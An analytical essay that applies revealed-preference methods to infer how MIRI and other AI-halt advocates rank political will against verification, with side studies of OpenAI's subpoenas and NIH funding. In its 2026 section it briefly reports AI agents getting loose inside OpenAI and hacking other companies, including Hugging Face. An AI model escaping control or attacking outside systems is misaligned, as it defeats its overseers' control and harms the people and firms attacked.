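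Spending on an activity can grow while the activity loses priority. Suppose a group spends 75 percent of its $4 million budget, or $3 million, on research. If the budget rises to $10 million and research's share falls to 40 percent, research gets $4 million.

The headline wasn't absurd, because MIRI had dropped strategies before. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that that assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to the alignment problem around 2003. In the 2024 announcement, Bourgon wrote that MIRI should just ditch any old belief or strategy that turned out to be wrong.

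Two of MIRI's leaders, Soares and Yudkowsky, had in fact lost faith in technical alignment. According to a footnote, both believed humanity should not attempt it at its current level of cognitive ability. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter humans who resulted. Others at MIRI were more hopeful.

Over the next two years, MIRI moved closer to what the headline had described. By December 2025, its research was mostly on governance, with little on alignment, though research still had a substantial share of the budget. The headline was therefore wrong about the announcement and about research in general, but nearly right about the later decline of alignment work.

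### OpenAI's subpoenas

Outsiders can also try to infer who is paying for a campaign from its goals. In 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was trying to restructure its business, which a nonprofit controlled. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now owned a rival AI company, was suing to stop it. Several nonprofits also opposed the plan or campaigned for AI laws. One of them, Encode, had filed a court brief supporting Musk's request to block the restructuring and had backed SB 53, a California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety practices.

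OpenAI used the lawsuit to subpoena some of these groups, asking about their funding and any links to Musk. NBC News reported in October 2025 that at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the company had also demanded his private messages about SB 53, which had nothing to do with Musk's lawsuit.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoena to Encode a routine step. He said Encode had inserted itself into an active case, and OpenAI wanted transparency about Encode's involvement and funding. Encode and the Midas Project, a small watchdog group that had also received a subpoena, said Musk did not fund them. Calvin accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate its critics. Joshua Achiam, who worked on OpenAI's mission, said publicly that the subpoenas didn't seem great, although he thought saying so might risk his career.

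By the end of that month, OpenAI had published no evidence to support the suspicion that Musk was paying for either group's campaign. He had once been a major donor to another recipient, the Future of Life Institute, but he made his well-known $10 million gift in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, and it doesn't show who was paying for the institute's work ten years later. OpenAI and its critics still disagreed about why the company had asked for so much.

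It wasn't unreasonable to ask whether Musk was funding opponents of the restructuring. Suppose there are 50 advocacy groups, Musk secretly funds two of them, and both oppose the restructuring. Another 18 oppose it for their own reasons. The chance that Musk funds a given group is 4 percent before an observer learns its position, and 10 percent once the observer learns that it opposes the restructuring. Opposition is some evidence of his funding, but 90 percent of the opponents would still be independent.

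Kwon could point to more than general opposition, since Encode had sided with Musk in court. But a group that distrusted OpenAI's plan had good reason to support a lawsuit against it, whoever filed it. Even proof of a donation would not show that the donor chose the group's aims, because donors often fund groups that already agree with them.

### Disease burden and the NIH budget

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, has faced a similar argument for decades. Patients' groups and some politicians have complained that it spends too little on diseases that harm many people, and critics have taken low spending on a disease as a sign that NIH doesn't care enough about it.

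*The Relation between Funding by the National Institutes of Health and the Burden of Disease* (Gross, Anderson and Powe, 1999) compares NIH's 1996 spending on 29 conditions with six measures of the burden each imposed. The broadest measure was the disability-adjusted life-year, a year of healthy life lost to early death or disability. Dying ten years early counts as ten of these, and living for 20 years with a condition that takes away a quarter of a person's health counts as five.

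| Measure of burden | Relation to NIH funding in 1996 |
|---|---|
| New cases | None found |
| Existing cases | None found |
| Days in hospital | None found |
| Deaths | Weak (correlation 0.40) |
| Years of life lost | Weak (correlation 0.42) |
| Disability-adjusted life-years | Strong (correlation 0.62) |

A correlation of 1 would mean that funding rose in a straight line with burden, and 0 would mean no such relation. Disability-adjusted life-years, which count lost years of healthy life, had a correlation of 0.62 with funding and accounted for a bit under two-fifths of its variation. An observer who counted patients would have concluded that NIH ignored the burden of disease, while one who used disability-adjusted life-years would have concluded that it paid considerable attention.

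For some diseases, whether funding looked generous or low also depended on the measure used. But AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia received relatively generous funding by each of the three measures that were related to funding. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lung condition often caused by smoking), peptic ulcers and perinatal conditions (which affect babies around the time of birth) received relatively little.

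*NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum et al., 2011) repeated the analysis for 29 conditions with 2006 funding data. Disability-adjusted life-years accounted for 33 percent of the variation in funding, so the match between funding and burden had not improved, although the Institute of Medicine had urged NIH in 1998 to give more weight to burden. AIDS received about $2.5 billion more than its burden in the United States would predict, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease received about $600 million less. Perinatal conditions, which had looked underfunded in the earlier study, received about $300 million more than predicted.

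NIH answered that disease burden is only one of its criteria. It also considers the quality of the proposed research, the need for a varied portfolio, and scientific opportunity, meaning how likely research on a problem is to make progress. It also warned that spending figures for individual diseases are imprecise, since a discovery about how cells divide may help with many cancers and some other diseases without being counted under any of them.

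Scientific opportunity matters here in the same way as an organization's productivity does in the two-factor model. Suppose one disease causes a country to lose a million years of healthy life and another causes it to lose 200,000. Spending $10 million on the first disease would prevent 0.1 percent of its harm, saving 1,000 years, while spending the same amount on the second would prevent 2 percent, saving 4,000. A funder that cares only about years of healthy life should choose the second disease, although the first does five times as much harm.

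NIH's reply doesn't fully answer the critics. Outsiders can't easily measure scientific opportunity, so an agency could cite it to defend almost any budget. Opportunity also depends partly on past spending, because a disease that few laboratories study will attract few promising proposals. In both studies, ten years apart, the lung disease received less funding than its burden would predict, which is a reason to ask NIH what it thinks is missing from that field. The correlations can't show whether the field lacks good ideas, trained researchers, pressure from patients or concern at NIH. The finding that funding follows burden only loosely has held up, but what it shows about NIH's priorities is still in dispute.

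### Four errors

People who concluded from MIRI's logic papers that it expected symbolic AI mistook a research topic for a forecast. An engineer can study how hospitals burn down without predicting that they will, and may have chosen hospitals because nobody else was studying them. An observer can infer a forecast from a research topic only if they know the research would be useless if the forecast were wrong.

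The aggregator mistook a shift in priorities for a decision to abandon an activity. A change in an organization's priorities shows which activity it now ranks higher, but not whether it will stop the other. Readers could have avoided this mistake by reading the announcement itself.

Those who suspected Musk was behind the nonprofits' campaigns mistook a shared goal for evidence that he funded them. Rivals, charities and members of the public can want the same outcome for different reasons, so an observer needs evidence about the money itself. That evidence can be hard to get without a subpoena when a charity keeps its donors private.

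NIH's critics treated a share of its budget as a measure of how much NIH valued the work. The same mistake underlies the simple rule that an organization's largest budget line shows what it considers the largest obstacle. As in the two-factor model, more precise accounts of spending would not help, because they would not show how much progress NIH expected from the next dollar.

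## Tests that reveal more than the size of a budget share

Economists have had some success inferring organizations' goals from their behavior, but they needed more than budget shares. They used data on the options an organization turned down or on what its last dollar achieved.

### The routes a highway agency rejected

In 1965 Phoebe Cottingham, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the economist Daniel McFadden how to analyze her data on where California's highway agency had routed its freeways. For each project, the agency had picked one route from several candidates. McFadden published his theory and the evidence in two papers, both called *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy* (1975 and 1976).

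His method gives each route a score, which is a weighted sum of features such as its construction cost and its benefits to drivers. The agency usually chooses the route with the highest score, but not always, because officials also respond to things the researcher can't see. If two routes have scores A and B, then

chance of choosing the second route = e^B / (e^A + e^B)

The researcher looks for the weights that make the agency's actual choices most probable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a route loses 0.5 points for every million dollars it costs and 0.01 points for every home in its path. One route costs $30 million and destroys 200 homes, so it scores −17. Another costs $32 million and destroys 50 homes, so it scores −16.5. The agency would choose the more expensive route about 62 percent of the time. Because a home counts for a fiftieth as much as a million dollars, the agency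 acts as if sparing a home were worth $20,000.

McFadden estimated weights for the California agency from its decisions. The weights describe the agency as if it had been trading each route's advantages against its drawbacks, whether or not any official thought that way.

The method works because the researcher knows what the agency rejected and what the alternatives would have cost. Applying it to MIRI would require a list of every project it had considered, including the ones it refused, with the cost and expected effect of each. The list would also have to be long, but a small nonprofit makes only a few large decisions a year.

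### When charities stop fundraising

In *The Revealed Objective Functions of Nonprofit Firms* (1986), Richard Steinberg used nonprofits' fundraising to test whether they try to provide as much service as possible or to have the largest possible budget.

Suppose a charity increases its fundraising spending in steps of $100,000, and the successive steps bring in $300,000, $180,000, $110,000, $60,000, $10,000 and then nothing. If it wants to provide services, it should stop after spending $300,000, because the next $100,000 would bring in only $60,000 and leave $40,000 less for its programs. If it wants a large budget, it should spend $500,000, because the fifth step still adds $10,000 to its income. At the stopping point, another dollar of fundraising brings in about a dollar in the first case and about nothing in the second.

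Steinberg used tax data to estimate how much an extra dollar of fundraising brought in. Judged by these estimates, nonprofits in welfare, education and the arts behaved as if they wanted to provide services, while those in health behaved as if they wanted large budgets.

Steinberg's results rely on reported fundraising costs, which Keating and colleagues later showed many charities report incorrectly. His method also assumes that managers know what their fundraising brings in. If they expected the fourth $100,000 spent on fundraising to raise $150,000 and it raised $60,000, a charity devoted to services would look like one that wanted a large budget. This is Manski's objection to assuming that people know the true probabilities.

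A similar test can rule out some motives for advocacy. MIRI spent far more on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* than the book earned, so it didn't publish the book for the royalties. The book may still have attracted donors, and the loss doesn't show which obstacle to a halt MIRI thinks is worse.

### Watching the split change

Nobody has data like McFadden's or Steinberg's for the organizations that want a halt, but an observer can watch how their budgets respond when circumstances change. In the product model, organizations with belief 1 and belief 2 both spend $4 million on advocacy and $2 million on verification. Suppose a scandal adds 10 percentage points to the chance of adequate political will and changes nothing else. An organization with belief 1 thinks it would have had to spend $1 million on advocacy to get the same gain, so it cuts advocacy to $3.5 million. An organization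 with belief 2 thinks it would have had to spend $2 million, so it cuts advocacy to $3 million. The smaller the cut, the more productive the organization thinks its advocacy is.

A technical breakthrough does the same for verification. If it adds 2 points, verification spending falls by $0.1 million under belief 1 and by $0.5 million under belief 2. An observer who has seen both responses can work out a and b, the two productivity figures. Suppose they turn out to be 2 and 5 points per million. Since the organization originally spent $2 million more on advocacy, its starting estimates in percentage points must satisfy

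V0 = 4 + 0.4·W0

Verification is then the weaker factor, unless the organization thinks the initial chance of will is below about 7 percent. Two changes have nearly solved an identification problem that more precise accounts could not solve.

A scandal or accident may also make officials easier to persuade. If, under belief 1, will rises from 20 to 30 percent and advocacy becomes twice as productive, the organization should raise its advocacy spending from $4 million to $4.25 million. Greater public concern by itself is a reason to spend less on advocacy, so an organization that spends more after a surge of concern probably thinks persuasion has become easier.

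### New money and unfamiliar work

How an organization spends an unrestricted gift can also help an observer infer its strategic beliefs. Old budgets reflect past grants and hiring decisions, but an organization can use an unrestricted gift to hire either researchers or advocates.

Suppose the organization receives another $2 million and can hire new staff who would add 10 percentage points per million to either factor, while its existing teams continue their work. Under belief 1, its current work has already raised both chances to 60 percent, so it divides the donation equally. Under belief 2, its work has raised verification to 24 percent and will to 60 percent, so it spends everything on verification. The new hires therefore show which belief the organization holds, even though its original budget would be the same under both. The test is less reliable if the donor might give again, because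 the leaders then have a reason to spend the money as the donor would like.

An organization also reveals its beliefs when it chooses work it is less skilled at. Group R's engineers can produce ten times as many units of verification as of will, so an observer learns little when they do verification research. If R takes up persuasion instead, it must value a unit of will at more than ten units of verification, or think it can quickly get better at persuasion.

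An organization's reasons are most informative when it gives them before anyone knows what will happen. A director who explains a decision afterward can choose whichever reason fits. Suppose she says in January that she will hire engineers once Congress takes up a halt. If Congress does so and she hires more publicists instead, that would show her reason was incomplete or insincere. For much the same reason, Samuelson wanted economists to make predictions that could fail.

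### Camels and hippos

An observer can also look for signs of the binding constraint itself. Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008) describe four in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, a handbook for economists who want to know what is holding back a country's growth. (Ricardo Hausmann is an economist, and not the philosopher Daniel Hausman.)

If a country lacks finance, for example, interest rates should be high, and investment should rise noticeably when credit becomes easier to get. Businesses should look for ways around the banks, such as borrowing from relatives. The businesses that do well should be those that need little outside money. Hausmann and colleagues compare this last sign to a desert, which has camels but no hippos because hippos need so much water.

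The same signs could distinguish verification from political will.

| Sign | If verification is the binding constraint | If political will is the binding constraint |
|---|---|---|
| A high price | Governments offer money or concessions for better inspections | Campaigners pay a lot for people who can persuade |
| A strong response when the constraint eases | Better monitoring soon leads to stronger agreements | Greater concern soon leads to stronger agreements |
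| Attempts to get around it | Negotiators choose limits they can check from outside | Campaigners look for routes that avoid reluctant governments |
| Survivors that need little of it | Agreements that need few inspections last | Measures that need little political support last |

When MIRI was hiring for its communications team in December 2025, it expected most salaries to be between $80,000 and $160,000, but it invited anyone comparable to a national media figure worth $500,000 a year to get in touch. That suggests MIRI would pay a lot for persuasion, but a fair comparison would require knowing the most it would pay an exceptional verification engineer.

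Campaigners are also looking for ways around governments. In November 2026, *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) urged people without technical skills to press AI companies to slow down or pause without government involvement, or to lobby the California state government. It recommended lobbying Washington if there was an incident about ten times as severe as the one in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. One would expect this advice if federal political will were the binding constraint, though Jurkovic also chose these routes because he thinks there is very little time.

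80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* argues directly that what's missing is will. It says most people in the United States, Europe and Australia already want more careful AI development but don't yet consider it extremely important. It also argues that the US government could easily stop the race if that were its top priority, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence and the machines they need come from a handful of factories. This is persuasive about a halt within the United States. An agreement with China is harder because each government would need assurance about data centers it doesn't control.

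These signs are evidence about the world, so they can show that an organization's belief is mistaken but not what the organization believes. They are also hard to interpret when both factors matter. In the product model, an increase in either factor raises the chance of a halt, so campaigners could see progress after a surge of public concern even if verification were the binding constraint.

### MIRI's change of course in 2023

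MIRI's move from alignment research to policy and communications is more revealing than its later budgets, because the new work didn't suit the skills of its staff. In the forum discussion of MIRI's announcement, a reader who welcomed the change wondered whether people recruited for their technical knowledge and their optimism about alignment could do the new work. Making the change also took time, and a member of the communications team at MIRI (2024) said in a forum reply that this was a large part of why the year had looked quiet from outside.

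MIRI also took a financial risk. In a status report, MIRI (2024) said it didn't know how many of the donors who had funded alignment research in 2019 would support the new work. If donors were unwilling, it would have to change its plans drastically. But it had about two years of reserves and thought the new strategy might be easier to fund because the case for it was simpler.

Bourgon gave two reasons in the strategy update. First, MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, which suggested that less time was left for alignment research. Second, MIRI had more hope in persuasion because its public communications had been moderately successful.

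Meanwhile, the public and policymakers were taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. The article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week, and according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it led to concerned questions at a White House press briefing. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind then signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year, Bourgon attended a Senate forum at which the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

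The order of events helps separate the two reasons. MIRI began to scale back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 but did not start its new public and governance work until 2023. In between, its annual spending fell to its lowest level of the 2019–2023 period. Losing hope in alignment was therefore enough to make MIRI do less alignment research but apparently not enough to make it campaign, which it began to do after it saw that people would listen.

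MIRI had long thought an international agreement would be very difficult to achieve. Bourgon wrote that the difficulties were so obvious that MIRI had, until recently, put much more hope in alignment. MIRI mostly left politics alone until it became more hopeful about the politics. An observer applying the simple rule would wrongly conclude from the new spending that MIRI had become more worried about political will.

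MIRI's change makes sense because alignment and a halt are partly alternatives. If researchers knew how to make superintelligence safe, the world might not need a halt, so MIRI could turn to whichever looked easier to make progress on. Its change therefore shows that it had revised its view of which was easier. In the model, greater public concern alone would have been a reason to spend less on persuasion, so MIRI must also have thought that its own advocacy could achieve more than before.

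In the discussion of the announcement, a commenter writing as a member of MIRI said that without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time, they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". Another commenter disputed that premise, arguing that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was intractable. If MIRI came to agree with the second commenter, it would probably move some money back to alignment research, even if governments were as unwilling to act as before.

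We can infer very little from the change about MIRI's view of verification. MIRI expanded its technical governance and communications teams together while its alignment research shrank. An organization that thought verification was the worse obstacle to a halt could have done the same.

### The summer and autumn of 2026

MIRI could apparently spend the large gifts of early 2026 as it liked, and a series of shocks followed. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), an essay for the book's first anniversary, describes how AI agents got loose inside OpenAI in May and began hacking other companies in July. On September 9, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned because he feared AI could cause human extinction. Public attention surged, as *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for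 "pacing" AI development, which Miotti dismissed as no answer to the extinction threat. By November, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Representative Yassamin Ansari was saying that Congress's top priority must be to rein in the companies, pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

MIRI had expected something like this. More than two years before the incidents, it wrote in its strategy update that early policy work might prove useful later if a major AI disaster, short of extinction, alarmed policymakers and voters. It therefore can't have invented that reason to suit the incidents.

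MIRI's leaders responded mostly with public statements. MIRI's blog post "Meeting the moment" opened with Coxon's resignation, the incidents, and the calls from company heads and more than a thousand employees for a slowdown. Another statement, written by Aaron Scher and endorsed by Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky on MIRI's behalf, noted that the policy world had only recently become aware of the danger. Scher is a verification researcher at MIRI, so counting staff by job title would have classified this piece of advocacy as research.

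In an interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame, *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), Soares said that the way out is political, not technical, and that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to stop any company or other country from going ahead alone. He doesn't think there are decades to negotiate, but he pointed out that international agreements often come quickly in a crisis. In October he called on governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026).

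By November 10, MIRI had launched an advertising campaign with the agency Don't Panic, including a film for cinemas and outdoor advertisements in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) was glad that MIRI was investing in communications but doubted the film would convince anyone new to the subject, because it didn't define superintelligence or explain why it would lead to extinction. Another reader thought it was fine, since many people already distrust AI companies.

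The campaign may not show that MIRI changed its mind about what to do, although it seems to pass several tests. MIRI launched it after a shock and a windfall, and cinema advertising is very different from mathematical research. But MIRI had planned to do more work of this kind before it received the gifts. In December 2025, it said it was expanding its communications and promised that 2026 would be "a year of ambitious experimentation" with new ways to reach receptive audiences. In the fundraiser discussion, it also said it meant to try things unlike anything it had done before, and offered the book as evidence that it could succeed at unfamiliar work. The gifts may only have made the campaign larger or earlier. MIRI may also have commissioned the film before September, since such films take time to make.

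The hiring evidence is weaker. MIRI's job advertisement *Technical Governance Researcher* shows that it has been recruiting for research as well as communications. In early November, thezvi's *AI #193* listed Zac Hill's move to MIRI among the week's news, but an observer can't infer anything about the split from one hire without knowing what he was hired to do.

To call the campaign a shift, an observer would need to know what it cost and how much MIRI spent on verification in the same months. The next two or three budgets should be more informative.

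| What MIRI does with the new money | What it would suggest | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Expands outreach much faster than research | Persuasion has become easier, or will is still very scarce | MIRI had already planned it, or it thinks time is short |
| Expands verification research much faster than outreach | Will is on its way, and verification will be the next obstacle | Officials are asking for technical help |
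| Expands both at the same rate | Very little | The two teams share new money out of habit |
| Returns to alignment research | Alignment looks more tractable, or a halt looks less so | A donor or a new researcher wants it |
| Keeps most of it in reserve | No available project looks good enough | It can't hire quickly enough |

Short timelines are the most awkward rival explanation. Jurkovic estimates that without a slowdown, superintelligence could arrive around early 2028, and that avoiding catastrophe may require a pause within 6 to 12 months. Someone who believed this would drop a five-year verification project even if verification were the binding constraint, but might keep research that could help quickly. Jurkovic, for example, recommends laying the technical foundations for a pause by measuring AI progress and how companies use their computing power. If MIRI ended only its slow verification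 projects, short timelines would be the more likely reason. If it also cut the fast ones to pay for advertising, it would more plausibly believe that political will is the binding constraint.

### How much each test should change an observer's mind

A simple calculation shows why a change can be better evidence than a share. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe MIRI. An observer starts with even odds between two possibilities, that an organization thinks political will is the binding constraint or that it thinks verification is. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, the new probability that it thinks will is the constraint is

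(chance of the evidence if it thinks so) / (that chance + chance of the evidence if it thinks verification is)

Suppose an organization that thinks the constraint is will has a 0.7 chance of spending most of its money on advocacy. One that thinks the constraint is verification has a 0.4 chance of doing the same, because of its skills, donors or allies. If an observer starts out thinking the two beliefs are equally likely, seeing a budget that is mostly advocacy raises the probability that the organization thinks the constraint is will from 50 percent to 0.7/1.1, or 64 percent.

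Suppose the observer instead sees the organization shift toward advocacy after an unrestricted windfall. The chance of this is 0.6 if the organization thinks the constraint is will and only 0.1 if it thinks the constraint is verification, since few of the other explanations apply. The probability that it thinks the constraint is will rises from 50 percent to 0.6/0.7, or 86 percent. The size of this increase depends on the ratio of the two chances, which is 6 for the shift and only 1.75 for the budget share.

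An observer who saw both could multiply the ratios to get odds of 10.5 to 1, or a probability of 91 percent. That figure would be too high if the two pieces of evidence had a common cause, such as a director who enjoys television. The evidence would also be weaker if the organization had already begun expanding its advocacy for other reasons. It might then have a 0.4 chance of making the same shift even if it thought verification was the constraint, and the probability would rise only to 60 percent.

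The same calculation applies to an organization's stated reasons, which can also be strategic. An organization that wants a halt has an interest in saying that only political will is missing, because this makes the halt sound achievable and gives supporters something to do. Suppose it has a 0.9 chance of saying this if it believes it and a 0.6 chance if it doesn't. The statement then raises the probability that it believes this from 50 to 60 percent. If the chance of saying it insincerely were only 0.1, the statement would raise the probability to 90 percent.

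Some of MIRI's statements are more credible because they are inconvenient. MIRI told readers that its policy efforts seemed very unlikely to succeed and that every other plan it knew of seemed worse, which a group that only wanted donations probably wouldn't say. Its claim to have lost hope in alignment is more convenient, because it strengthens the case for a halt. But MIRI began cutting its own alignment research at least a year before it had a campaign to promote, and those cuts are better evidence of its pessimism than anything it wrote afterward.
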